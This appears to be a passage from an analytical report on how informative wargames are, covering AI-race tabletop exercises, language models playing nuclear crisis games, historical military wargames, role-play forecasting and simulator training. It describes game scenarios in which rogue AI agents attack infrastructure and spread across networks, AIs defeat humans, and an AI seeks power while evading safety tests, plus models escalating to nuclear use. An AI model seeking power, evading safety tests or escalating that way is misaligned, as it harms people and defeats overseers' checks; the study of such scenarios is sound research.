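The last column is evidence about the players, who were mostly Americans and Europeans imagining how other people would behave. The facilitators found that China usually acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. The players may have judged China's interests well, or they may have portrayed how people worried about AI would like a government to act. The facilitators also say that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly for the world. This result deserves little weight, because they noticed that even American players struggled to switch from portraying one party's president to the other's.

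In RAND's scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer networks worldwide. The players most wanted to know who was responsible, which was almost inevitable because the script hid the culprit in the first half.

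Smith and colleagues built the uncertainty about who had attacked into the scenario, so it is more informative that the players found their best responses to be incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

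Those players were less senior than the setting suggests. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former government principals or staff. Eleven of those 17 took part in the same run.

Two variants of the AI Futures exercise show how much one role's instructions can affect the outcome. In one, the US government was unusually competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, but it had too little computing power and influence to make the Americans agree, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both games concluded that China has much less leverage than the US in seeking a pause. Each variant was played only once, so the players may have mattered as much as the roles, and the project's director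 thought China could have played more aggressively.

### How far to trust the records

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their accounts are not three independent observations. They also ruled differently on some matters, including nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI turned out to be.

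A facilitator filled in the standard record form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of all games. To prepare the paper, each facilitator reread the forms from his own games and listed answers to three broad questions. The facilitators then grouped these answers with the help of a fourth author who had not run any games. The paper's claims that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games" rely heavily on memory.

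The players were also a narrow group who tended to be young, educated and affluent, and most groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk. The game leaves out small companies as major actors, although start-ups developed many of the most innovative products of the period. The paper calls for other teams to build and run similar games so that people can compare the results.

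Another problem is that Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk. Its designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid change seriously. They were surprised when real progress came closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. The facilitators report that some players changed their beliefs considerably, and they planned a separate study with surveys and interviews to check this. Even if they are right, these changes are not evidence that the game resembles the future, because a vivid scenario can persuade people whether or not it is accurate.

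### What can a research agenda take from these games?

RAND's exercises produce the most usable material because the organisers ask directly what was missing. Players wanted to know which computer-controlled physical systems were most vulnerable, which ones the government could disconnect, and how much a shutdown would harm the economy and the public. Researchers could answer much of this before any crisis.

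The discussions also showed that responsibility for some decisions was unclear. Players doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of privately owned robots and vehicles, many of them imported, and did not know what arrangement with companies would make it possible. They were unsure whether the experts who would analyse a hostile AI should work inside government or at AI companies, which employ most of the relevant talent. Some players wanted the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

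The tools players wanted included rapid analysis of captured AI models, ways to counterattack a rogue AI, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. Players in one run also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they planned to use for coordination. The other three groups missed this, but it is still a good reason to examine emergency communications.

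In another scenario, "Two Moonshots", the difficulty was a lack of technical judgement. RAND's *Infinite Potential* says that players had to assess the claims about AI capabilities behind a Chinese programme's timetable and a US company's request for government support. Methods that let outsiders check such claims would therefore be useful well before anyone builds AGI.

However, the players could add capabilities to the wish lists without giving up others. Notetakers also recorded needs that they thought a discussion implied, so the lists may partly reflect their own interpretations. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place, for instance by letting players identify the attacker quickly. If similar groups still chose badly, the capability would be less valuable than it seemed. The reruns would be a better basis for setting priorities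 than counting how often people asked for a capability.

Intelligence Rising raises broader research questions. Its facilitators came to think that if one country builds transformative AI first, an agreement protecting each state's autonomy is critical. But they could not see what would stop that country from breaking the agreement, and they consider the design of such agreements understudied. They also noticed that players rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, even though companies often deceived governments.

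In the AI Futures game with the worried Chinese government, US companies' safety tests missed the AI's dangerous goals. The tests looked for flagrant misconduct, but the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. Participants decided that the tests would fail, so this is not a finding about real tests. It does suggest checking whether current tests would detect an AI that gains power mainly by persuading people.

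*AI 2027* is the clearest case of games influencing later work. The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, but does not say which parts changed as a result. Its current exercise starts from a point in that scenario, so any resemblance between the two is only weak evidence for either. The Intelligence Rising facilitators became more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected Western states. They also added rules for computing power after a player asked for them. Neither they nor Smith and colleagues report that a government or company changed a policy, budget or research programme because of a game.

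### Can language models take the players' places?

Suitable participants are hard to gather, and RAND schedules an exercise only when it can count on at least ten. Language models could play thousands of games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how they behave by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

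Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these options, without numbers showing how extreme each was. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that made the move knew.

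At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases involved GPT-5.2. Payne writes in the main text that accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser choices into all-out war, but in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it.

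GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale, where nuclear use begins at 450, was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the change resembles the problem with the last turn in Intelligence Rising, and designers of games for people or models should vary how the games end.

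Some of the models' reasoning repeated their instructions. In scenarios about a rising power, the instructions included a statement that the power's chance might not come again, and Claude cited that statement. But Payne counts talk of closing windows of opportunity in these scenarios as support for a theory of why rising powers take risks. When the briefing called Gemini's leader unpredictable, Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool.

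Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show how people would have acted under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared 214 national security experts with the language models of the time in a simulated US–China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and failed to capture meaningful differences in character. The size of the gap may have changed with newer models, but Payne's results with deadlines suggest that framing still strongly affects how models act.

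Payne thinks models could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where they reason like people and where they don't. Models could already do the narrower job of testing a game's rules. A designer could have models play Intelligence Rising hundreds of times, with and without a known last turn or with different odds of unsafe AI, and see which results change. People would then need to play the versions that matter most. Models are a poorer substitute for people in RAND's exercises, where the organisers want to learn what officials know about their own departments, including which powers they lack and whom they would have to call.

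## How well have wargames anticipated real wars?

Nobody can yet compare a game about an AI race with a real AI race. But armed forces have played wargames since the nineteenth century, and some of the wars they prepared for later happened.

### The Naval War College games

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College built its courses around wargames. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later told the college that officers had played the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Advocates of wargaming cite this success more than any other.

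The claim is false if taken literally. John Curry, who republishes old professional wargames and has replayed many of them, compared the college's 1936 rules with the naval battles of 1941–45. The games reproduced many features of the war but got others wrong. They also left out the Japanese Type 93 "Long Lance" torpedo, which had a range of about 20 kilometres, comparable to that of a cruiser's guns. Until 1943, the US Navy did not realise that Japan had such a weapon and blamed submarines for the hits on its cruisers. Curry does not blame the rule writers, who could not include a torpedo that American intelligence had missed, but the omission meant that nobody could learn about it from the games.

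The claim is also weaker praise than it sounds. If officers play a war in enough different ways, almost anything that happens will resemble something from one of the games. In 1941, an officer who had watched them all would have had a long list of possible events but no way to tell which to expect.

Historians who value the games mostly defend them for reasons other than prediction. John Lillard's study shows that their scenarios often differed from the war that followed, sometimes deliberately, because an unlikely scenario forced officers to innovate. Norman Friedman thinks the games probably made a vital difference to American tactics and strategy, since the college used its students as researchers. This is plausible but hard to test, because the navy also held large exercises at sea in the same years and nobody knows how it would have fought without the games.

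The clearest evidence that the games were useful is that they helped to discredit a plan to sail directly from Pearl Harbor to relieve the Philippines if Japan attacked. Many American officers favoured this plan for years. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) recounts that games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that the fleet would first need supply bases in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands. Supporters of the direct route held out until the mid-1930s. Players could find this flaw without predicting Japan's behaviour in much detail, because distances and fuel consumption were already known.

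### Different rules, different wars

Designers of later games had more data and better analysis but still disagreed about basic facts. Curry compared declassified wargame rules from 1976 to 1984 for a war between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He looked for cases where several sets of rules covered what seemed to be exactly the same weapon and situation.

| Situation | Lowest figure in any rules | Highest figure in any rules |
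|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tank's shot succeeds | 6% | 96% |
| Chance that an anti-tank missile succeeds | 26% | 83% |
| Defensive advantage of a tank that hides its hull behind a slope | 10% | 42% |

At the lowest figure, a tank needs about 17 shots for each success, and at the highest about one. Curry did not compare these figures with combat records, so we can't tell from the table which rules were most accurate. The figures can't all be right, and officers trained on different rules would have had very different ideas of a tank battle.

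Test data would not necessarily settle the matter. Curry cites historical research that found soldiers shoot about ten times worse in combat than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in those exercises than on a firing range. A designer who used accuracy figures from the range could therefore overestimate accuracy in combat about a hundredfold.

Some games also left out things that could have decided the war. Curry found one while playing *Megablitz*, a hobby game in which units that run out of supplies can neither move nor attack. In the game, the Warsaw Pact kept running short of trucks. A Soviet tank division on the offensive in 1980 needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day and had about 1,500 vehicles to carry them, but before 1973 a division had only about 250 vehicles for this. Curry concludes that until the mid-1970s a Soviet attack would have run out of supplies in about three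 days if NATO had made the attackers fight for their advance.

He found no sign of this weakness in a British Army game of 1956, an American one of 1965 or the main books about Cold War gaming. Most such games remain classified or have disappeared, so some officers may have noticed the weakness in one of those. Nobody fought the war, so his conclusion rests only on arithmetic and a hobby game. Still, players could discover the shortage only if their game included supply rules.

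More recent games did not clearly do better. *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a commercial board game from 2003, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would immediately send as many. The fighting that began in 2014 mostly involved small units, along with drones and a contest for international opinion, and Curry judged the game's assumptions about scale completely wrong. Such a judgment can depend on when it is made. Curry wrote before February 2022, when Russia invaded with well over 100,000 troops. The game's estimate of the Russian force now looks much better, although NATO still sent no army.

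Like tank games, games about AI need odds for uncertain events, such as the chance in Intelligence Rising that a hastily deployed AI turns out to be safe. Their designers have no equivalent of the firing ranges where tank odds could be measured.

### What a game can show

Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, examined what people can legitimately learn from a game. He used a scale from another wargamer, John Hanley, that ranks problems by how much about them is unknown. The scale starts with engineering problems, whose elements are all known. It then moves to problems with known odds, such as where in an area of ocean a submarine is likely to be, and then to contests whose result depends on what several independent players choose. Much of war and much of the future of AI fall at the far end, where people understand too little about important parts of a problem to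 describe it in any of these ways.

Games suit such problems because they don't require a complete model, but this also makes their results uncertain. Rubel calls the results "indicative", meaning that at best they point to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects. Someone still has to judge whether those links exist outside the game.

Some results need less judgement. In one homeland security game, officials from a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless they formally requested it. That rule of American government holds however unrealistic the imaginary disaster was. RAND's players made the same kind of discovery when they could not say who had the authority to shut down privately owned robots. When commanders use real communications equipment in a game, researchers can also measure how long their orders take to arrive. Claims about which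 ships would be sunk are much less secure, because they depend on the simulated world.

Rubel warns that games can also produce "valid-looking garbage". An umpire may use the wrong table, or a faulty display may put an enemy unit in the wrong place, and every later decision then depends on the mistake. Players may be bored or not understand the doctrine they are testing. They also tend to take more risks than real commanders, because no lives are at stake and, as in Intelligence Rising, nothing happens after the last move.

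His example from 2000 is more worrying because nothing visibly went wrong. That year's Global War Game, an annual event at the college, examined whether computer networks would help commanders by letting them decide faster. In the scenario, the American side was on the brink of war and would suffer catastrophic losses unless it acted quickly. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions. These let the commanders below them strike first and win a crushing victory, and the official report praised the speed of networked command.

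Rubel, who watched the game, thought its imaginary national leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. The commanders acted quickly, but real political leaders might have taken so long to authorise an attack that faster networks would have made little difference. METR's game had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because players learned immediately when an agent had failed.

How umpires reach their rulings also affects what a result means. If fixed rules decide every move, an analyst can work backwards from the result to the choices and rules that produced it, and ask whether the rules are realistic. If umpires decide freely, they may choose the situation the sponsor needs for the next move and then invent a plausible way of getting there. Rubel thinks such games can still expose defects in a plan, but would not use one to predict who would win. METR's exercise and the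 AI Futures Project's game both rely heavily on free rulings, so the same caution applies to their endings.

Counting how often something happens across different games does not solve the problem. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires sank the ships after carefully working out whether they could defend themselves, and in the other, they sank them to see how the command staff would handle the reports. An analyst who counted both games would conclude that the type was vulnerable, although the sinkings in the second game had nothing to do with the ships' defenses.

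### One play is one draw

A student on a wargaming course once complained that he was playing "a dice game, not a capabilities game" after a small Red force had heavily defeated his larger Blue fleet. To reflect Red's weakness, the rules let it score a hit only on a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die, but Red rolled five hits in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Anyone who saw only that game would have badly misjudged how the two fleets compared.

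A game without dice has the same difficulty, because other players would make different choices, and the same players might too on another day. Each play produces one of many possible outcomes, and most large wargames take place only once. The table gives the chance that an outcome appears at least once, assuming independent plays.

| How often the outcome occurs in the long run | Seen in 1 play | Seen at least once in 10 plays | Seen at least once in 30 plays |
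|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all plays | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 play in 10 | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 1 play in 100 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A team that plays ten times without a disaster has not shown that disasters are rare, because even if one play in five ended in disaster, the team would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing none. If a team plays only once and that play ends in disaster, it learns even less about how often disasters happen, because an exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of disaster runs from 2.5% to 100%.

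More plays narrow the range, but they cannot confirm that the rules are realistic, as with the safety dice in Intelligence Rising. Plays that share players or an umpire are also not fully independent.

Repetition is more useful for comparing versions of a game. One research group has run the same three-hour nuclear crisis more than 100 times, with over 500 players in all. They told some teams that they had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, told others that their own system was vulnerable, told a third set both things and told the rest neither. Because they assigned teams at random, they could attribute consistent differences in the teams' choices to this information. To make so many runs practical, they used fictional countries, gave each team only one move per scenario and had nobody play the enemy. Such a game can show whether hacking makes players more willing to use nuclear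 weapons, but not how a war would unfold.

The real war also shows only one of the outcomes that were possible. If a game gave an event a 30% chance and the event never happened, the estimate could still have been right. Judging such estimates requires many forecasts about many conflicts, and wargames have rarely produced that kind of record. The closest record comes from much smaller conflicts.

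### Forecasting real disputes by acting them out

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-play on six real disputes, combining new experiments with earlier ones by J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues. The disputes included a nurses' strike, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and an argument among a steel company's managers over how many new plants to buy. The descriptions of the disputes hid or left out details that might have identified the cases.

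The role-players were mostly students. In the new experiments, each read a description of one role, adopted it and then read about the dispute. Groups with one player for each role acted out the negotiations, usually for up to an hour. Each group's decision, chosen from a list of possible outcomes, served as its forecast. Other students read about the dispute and picked the outcome they thought most likely, without role-playing. Green also asked for forecasts from experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

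Across the six disputes, 64% of the 158 role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of 99 forecasts by 21 game theorists and 28% of 207 forecasts by students using unaided judgement. Random guessing would have been correct 27% of the time.

Critics suggested that game theorists might forecast some kinds of conflict more accurately. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. It also dropped one of the original six. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

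| Dispute | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| American football pay | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
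| Steel company investment | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average | 28% | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) |

Role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If each method had been equally likely to come out ahead in each dispute, the chance of this would have been 1 in 256. Neither experience nor extra time made the game theorists more accurate. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students, managers and others beforehand how accurate each group would be. The median respondent expected game theorists to get 50% right and role-players 40%.

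Repeating the role-play with different groups helped here too. A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but the groups' most common answer was correct in seven of the eight disputes. The game theorists' most common answer was correct in only three.

The dispute that Green dropped in 2005 was the only one in which game theorists had done better than role-players, with 84% correct against 76%. It concerned a drug company's board and the users of one of its drugs. Green had a reasonable ground for excluding it, since nobody played the users and the board therefore had no opponent. Including it makes the averages 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-players, so role-players still did better overall. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the original study's design had, if anything, favoured game theory, but he was not an independent judge because much of the role-play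 data was his.

The experiments may not have tested game theory at all. Green emailed 558 experts in the first study, and only 21 returned forecasts. They were unpaid, spent less than 40 minutes on each dispute on average and apparently built no formal models. The experiments therefore compared role-play with the quick opinions of people who know game theory. A fairer test would pay experts to model each dispute and give them time to do it.

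A bigger problem for planners is that the participants chose from lists of outcomes, and for six of the eight disputes the researchers compiled the list after the dispute had ended. Choosing from a list that includes the right answer is much easier than thinking of the answer, and thinking of possible outcomes is a large part of planning for a new technology.

Most of the eight disputes were also small, and none became a war. Only one was between governments. Iraq and Syria massed troops in 1975 after a new Syrian dam reduced the flow of the Euphrates, and the dispute ended when Syria released more water. Nine of ten role-play groups and six of eight game theorists predicted this correctly, but the samples are too small for the difference to mean much. Students can probably imagine how an underpaid nurse feels more easily than how a head of government would respond to a rogue AI.

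Even so, *Role Thinking* offers a result that is easy to use. It tested the advice, often given to planners, to consider the other side's point of view. In the study, 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates thought about how each side in nine disputes would see the situation, without acting it out. The naval students got 31% right and the undergraduates 33%, when guessing would have scored 28%. Groups that acted out the same disputes got 60% right. A safety team that wants to know how a rival laboratory would respond to an offer should therefore have several small groups act out the negotiation, rather than ask one colleague to imagine it. If it can't gather enough players, it could compare the case systematically with similar past ones, as forecasters did in related experiments, where they got 45% right.

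### Which games people remember

The record of famous wargames is much less systematic than these experiments. People tend to talk about games that seem to have predicted something and games that failed dramatically, such as Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway and the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. They have little reason to mention a game that predicted a war that never happened or was partly right about a forgotten event.

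Green tells a typical success story. When New Zealand split up its state-owned electricity generator in 1999, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The behaviour in the simulations was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. A manager later said that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost". He would probably not have told this story if the executives had been right to ignore the simulations.

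The American Sigma games of 1964 have a similar reputation. Officials in Washington played out a growing war in Vietnam in which American bombing failed to make the North give up, as also happened after sustained bombing began in 1965. The historian H. R. McMaster treats the games as a warning that American leaders disregarded. But Americans played the North Vietnamese and a control team ruled on the results, so the outcome depended heavily on what those people already believed about North Vietnam's determination. By Rubel's standards, the games could show that the bombing plan relied on a doubtful assumption, but not that the plan would fail. At least one leader also considered the warning rather than ignoring it. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, took part in the games that year, was not persuaded, and still supported bombing.

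Even poor forecasters will produce some successes like these. Suppose an organisation plays 20 different games about a possible war, and each has a 10% chance of closely resembling what later happens. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If people remember only that game, wargaming will look far more accurate than it is.

Professional wargamers do not usually keep the records needed to correct this impression. When 17 of them met in 2017 to discuss what makes a game valid, they agreed on a working definition, which *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) calls necessary but insufficient. It requires that the sponsor's objectives be suitable for a game, that the players play it as designed, that the report be honest and complete, and that the sponsor accept the game as valid. A game could meet all four conditions even if later events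 contradicted it.

Selective memory weakens claims about probability much more than claims about possibility. Measuring how often games are right would require a full list of them, including the forgotten ones, with predictions written down before the event. A single well-documented discovery, such as the fleet's need for Pacific bases, is still evidence even if the other games are forgotten, and planners could check it without trusting the game.

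## Does training in simulated conditions improve real performance?

A wargame can leave its players better prepared even if it predicts events poorly. This depends on transfer of training, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. Researchers can rarely measure transfer to war, because they cannot randomly assign troops to training and then send them into battle to compare the results. The best-known evidence comes from the Vietnam War, when the US Navy and Air Force flew the same type of fighter against the same enemy but trained their pilots differently.

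### The Topgun school

In air combat between 1965 and 1968, the United States shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) contrasts this with the Korean War, when the Air Force's ratio was 4.7 to 1 in the first years and 13.9 to 1 in the last. The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, so the Air Force and Navy had more than three years to respond before heavy air combat resumed in 1972.

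The Air Force decided that its problems were mainly technical. It added a gun to its F-4 Phantoms, tried new missiles and looked for ways to warn pilots of approaching MiGs. It strictly limited manoeuvres in training to avoid accidents, and its pilots practised only against aircraft like their own.

The Navy had Captain Frank Ault investigate everything from missile manufacture to pilot training. He criticised the missiles, but he also found that crews often did not recognise when they were in a position to fire one, according to *Topgun in the Mid-1980s*. On his recommendation, the Navy founded its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, whose first class graduated in April 1969.

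*Wargaming to Win* (Maxwell, 2021) describes a four-week course with three weeks of air combat. Students fought small, agile A-4s that imitated the MiG-17 and faster aircraft that imitated the MiG-21. The instructors knew how to imitate these fighters because they had flown captured ones. Graduates became training officers in their squadrons, and instructors took a shortened course to squadrons about to deploy. More than 200 aviators had attended by mid-1972, but the school influenced many more.

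| | MiGs shot down, 1965–68 | Own losses | Ratio | MiGs shot down, 1972–73 | Own losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 29 | 12 | 2.4 to 1 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force | 81 | 36 | 2.3 to 1 | 48 | 23 | 2.1 to 1 |

These are Maxwell's figures. Angevine counts more kills and losses in the first period and one more Air Force loss in the second, but the pattern is the same. The Navy's ratio rose fivefold while the Air Force's hardly changed. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) reports analyst Barry Watts's view that the two periods are as close to a controlled experiment as combat offers. It also gives the Navy's improvement as twenty-four-fold, which is wrong. The improvement was eightfold even compared with the Navy's poor last 13 months before the bombing stopped, when it shot down nine MiGs for six losses.

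### How much of the improvement came from training?

Two losses are too few to establish a ratio of 12 to 1. One more loss would have made it 8 to 1, and two more would have made it 6 to 1. *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) gives 6 to 1 as the Navy's ratio for 1972. If each of the 26 kills and losses came from an independent fight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio has limits of about 3 to 1 and 100 to 1. On the same assumption, a change as large as the Navy's would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap between the two services in 1972–73 is less likely to be due to chance, since it would arise less than 2% of the time if they had been equally good.

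The fights were not really independent, because a third of the Navy's kills came on a single day, 10 May 1972, when it shot down eight MiGs without loss. William Sayers, a former military analyst writing for HistoryNet, counts 11 kills and three losses for the Navy in the rest of the war, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. That is close to its ratio of 3.5 to 1 in 1967, before Topgun existed. The later fights may have been harder, since North Vietnamese pilots responded to their defeat on 10 May by returning to fast ambushes from behind. The Navy had also founded the school after an unusually bad year, so some recovery was likely anyway.

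The services also fought in different conditions. Air Force pilots flew in from Thailand over land, where enemy radar tracked them early and MiGs had time to get behind them. Navy pilots came from the sea, and ships with good radar warned them of MiGs. In Sayers's figures, 65% of Air Force losses were aircraft fighting defensively, compared with 20% of Navy and Marine losses. The Navy also met few of the more dangerous MiG-21s. Seven of the eight aircraft it shot down on 10 May were older MiG-17s.

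Several other things improved or differed along with the training:

- The Navy fitted better radar to its warning ships in early 1967 and trained the controllers who guided its fighters. The new radar was already working for part of the first period, so it cannot explain the whole change, but the controllers' training may have contributed.
- The Navy's newest heat-seeking Sidewinder missile scored 23 kills from 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version scored 4 from 31 attempted launches. Topgun taught crews to prefer the Sidewinder to the less reliable Sparrow, so the effects of the missile and the training are hard to separate.
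- The Air Force did not require any pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one. By June 1968, its pilots facing MiGs had an average of 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965. Experienced Navy crews kept returning.

The graduates scored 60% of the Navy's kills, but it is hard to tell how much the course helped, because the school chose career officers and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes its early students as experienced crews. To judge the course from that figure, we would need to know what share of the fights the graduates flew in and how good they were beforehand. Pilots' results vary widely even without special schooling, since the same article says that 4% of pilots scored 40% of the kills in the Second World War.

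The Air Force later improved its results considerably without a new school. In June and July 1972, its Phantoms shot down eight MiGs, and it lost 13 Phantoms. In August it opened Teaball, a control centre that combined radar with intercepted enemy radio messages to warn pilots of MiGs. From then until October, the Phantoms shot down 21 MiGs for six losses, five of them while Teaball was out of order. Hankins concludes that Topgun worked, but less well than Teaball. His numbers are also small, but they are a good reason not to credit training with all of the Navy's improvement.

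Topgun probably helped, though the size of its effect is unknown. The course addressed weaknesses that Ault had found before the fighting resumed, and Air Force crews interviewed after the war named training as the main reason for the Navy's better ratio. Navy crews returning from combat said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". These are opinions, but they come from people who had experienced the combat and, in the Navy's case, the practice too.

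### Measuring transfer

Flight instructors can measure transfer more directly, because they can give some students time in a simulator and see how many hours of real flying each group then needs to reach the same standard. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

(control group's real hours − simulator group's real hours) / simulator hours

A ratio of 0.5 means each hour in the simulator saves half an hour in the air. The ratio usually depends on how long people practise, as this invented example illustrates.

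| Simulator hours | Real hours still needed | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the added hours alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | – |
| 5 | 44 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Suppose a simulator hour costs a quarter as much as a flying hour. The last ten of the 20 simulator hours then cost as much as 2.5 hours of flying and save only two, so the school should have stopped earlier. The overall ratio of 0.55 doesn't show this, because the 20 hours together still save more than they cost. The school would discover it only by testing groups with different amounts of practice.

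Real training also has diminishing returns. *Finding the Right Balance* (Schänk, Thie and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Navy, cites an Army analysis in which more than eight repetitions of a task brought little or no further improvement on average. It also cites a study in which simulator practice improved pilots' bombing accuracy, but the gains levelled off after 24 simulated missions.

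A safety team could calculate a similar ratio for practice with imagined AI. If a group spent one week on exercises and then doubled its output with real AI four weeks sooner than a similar group that did no exercises, the ratio would be 4. Kwa's players estimated how fast they were during the game, which doesn't measure whether they would later learn faster.

### Getting better at the simulator

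Many studies of simulators never measure whether the training improves real performance. One large example is *Distributed Mission Operations Within-Simulator Training Effectiveness Baseline Study* (Schreiber and Bennett, 2006), a US Air Force study of 76 F-16 teams (384 pilots) that trained for five days in linked simulators. At the start and end of the week, each team defended a location against attackers in mirror-image simulated scenarios. In the final test, 58% fewer attackers reached their target than in the first, and the teams lost 55% fewer F-16s.

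This is strong evidence that the pilots improved, and expert observers agreed, including some who didn't know whether the performances they rated came before or after the training. But the final test was also in the simulator, so part of the gain could come from learning how the simulated radar behaved, how the computer-controlled enemies attacked or what the organisers liked to put in a scenario. Schreiber and Bennett regard the improvement as more impressive because the pilots were already combat-ready. Such pilots also had less left to learn about flying an F-16, so their improvement could equally suggest that they were learning the simulator. The study's title rightly limits the claim to "within-simulator" performance.

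Of 327 pilots, 311 also strongly agreed that they would recommend the training. This shows that they thought the week was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they would survive longer in combat.

There is much less evidence from real aircraft. Schänk and colleagues found no sound basis for judging how much simulators contributed to fighter pilots' proficiency. They mention three air-to-air studies with control groups, from 1975, 1977 and 1980, and none since. They also summarise a 1998 review by Caretta and Dunlap, which found only 13 studies from the previous twelve years on transfer from simulators to flying. These studies suggested that simulators help people learn to land, bomb accurately and control an aircraft by its instruments. Many had methodological problems, and none tested complex skills such as fighting several opponents at once.

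The RAND comparison also shows that the value of simulation depends on the job. Navy fighter pilots spent about one hour a month in simulators, partly because few were available and they reproduced the aircraft poorly. Crews hunting submarines from patrol aircraft spent more than 20 hours a month in simulators before a deployment, and surface ships used some form of simulation in almost all their anti-submarine training. Sonar operators never see the submarine, only signals on a screen, so practising with recorded signals is almost the same as the real task. For fighter pilots, no simulator of the time could reproduce the forces of a hard turn.

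Much AI safety work resembles the sonar operator's job in this respect. An engineer who investigates a misbehaving agent reads logs and types commands, so an exercise can give her the same logs and controls. It cannot as easily reproduce a tired team or the commercial cost of shutting down a product.

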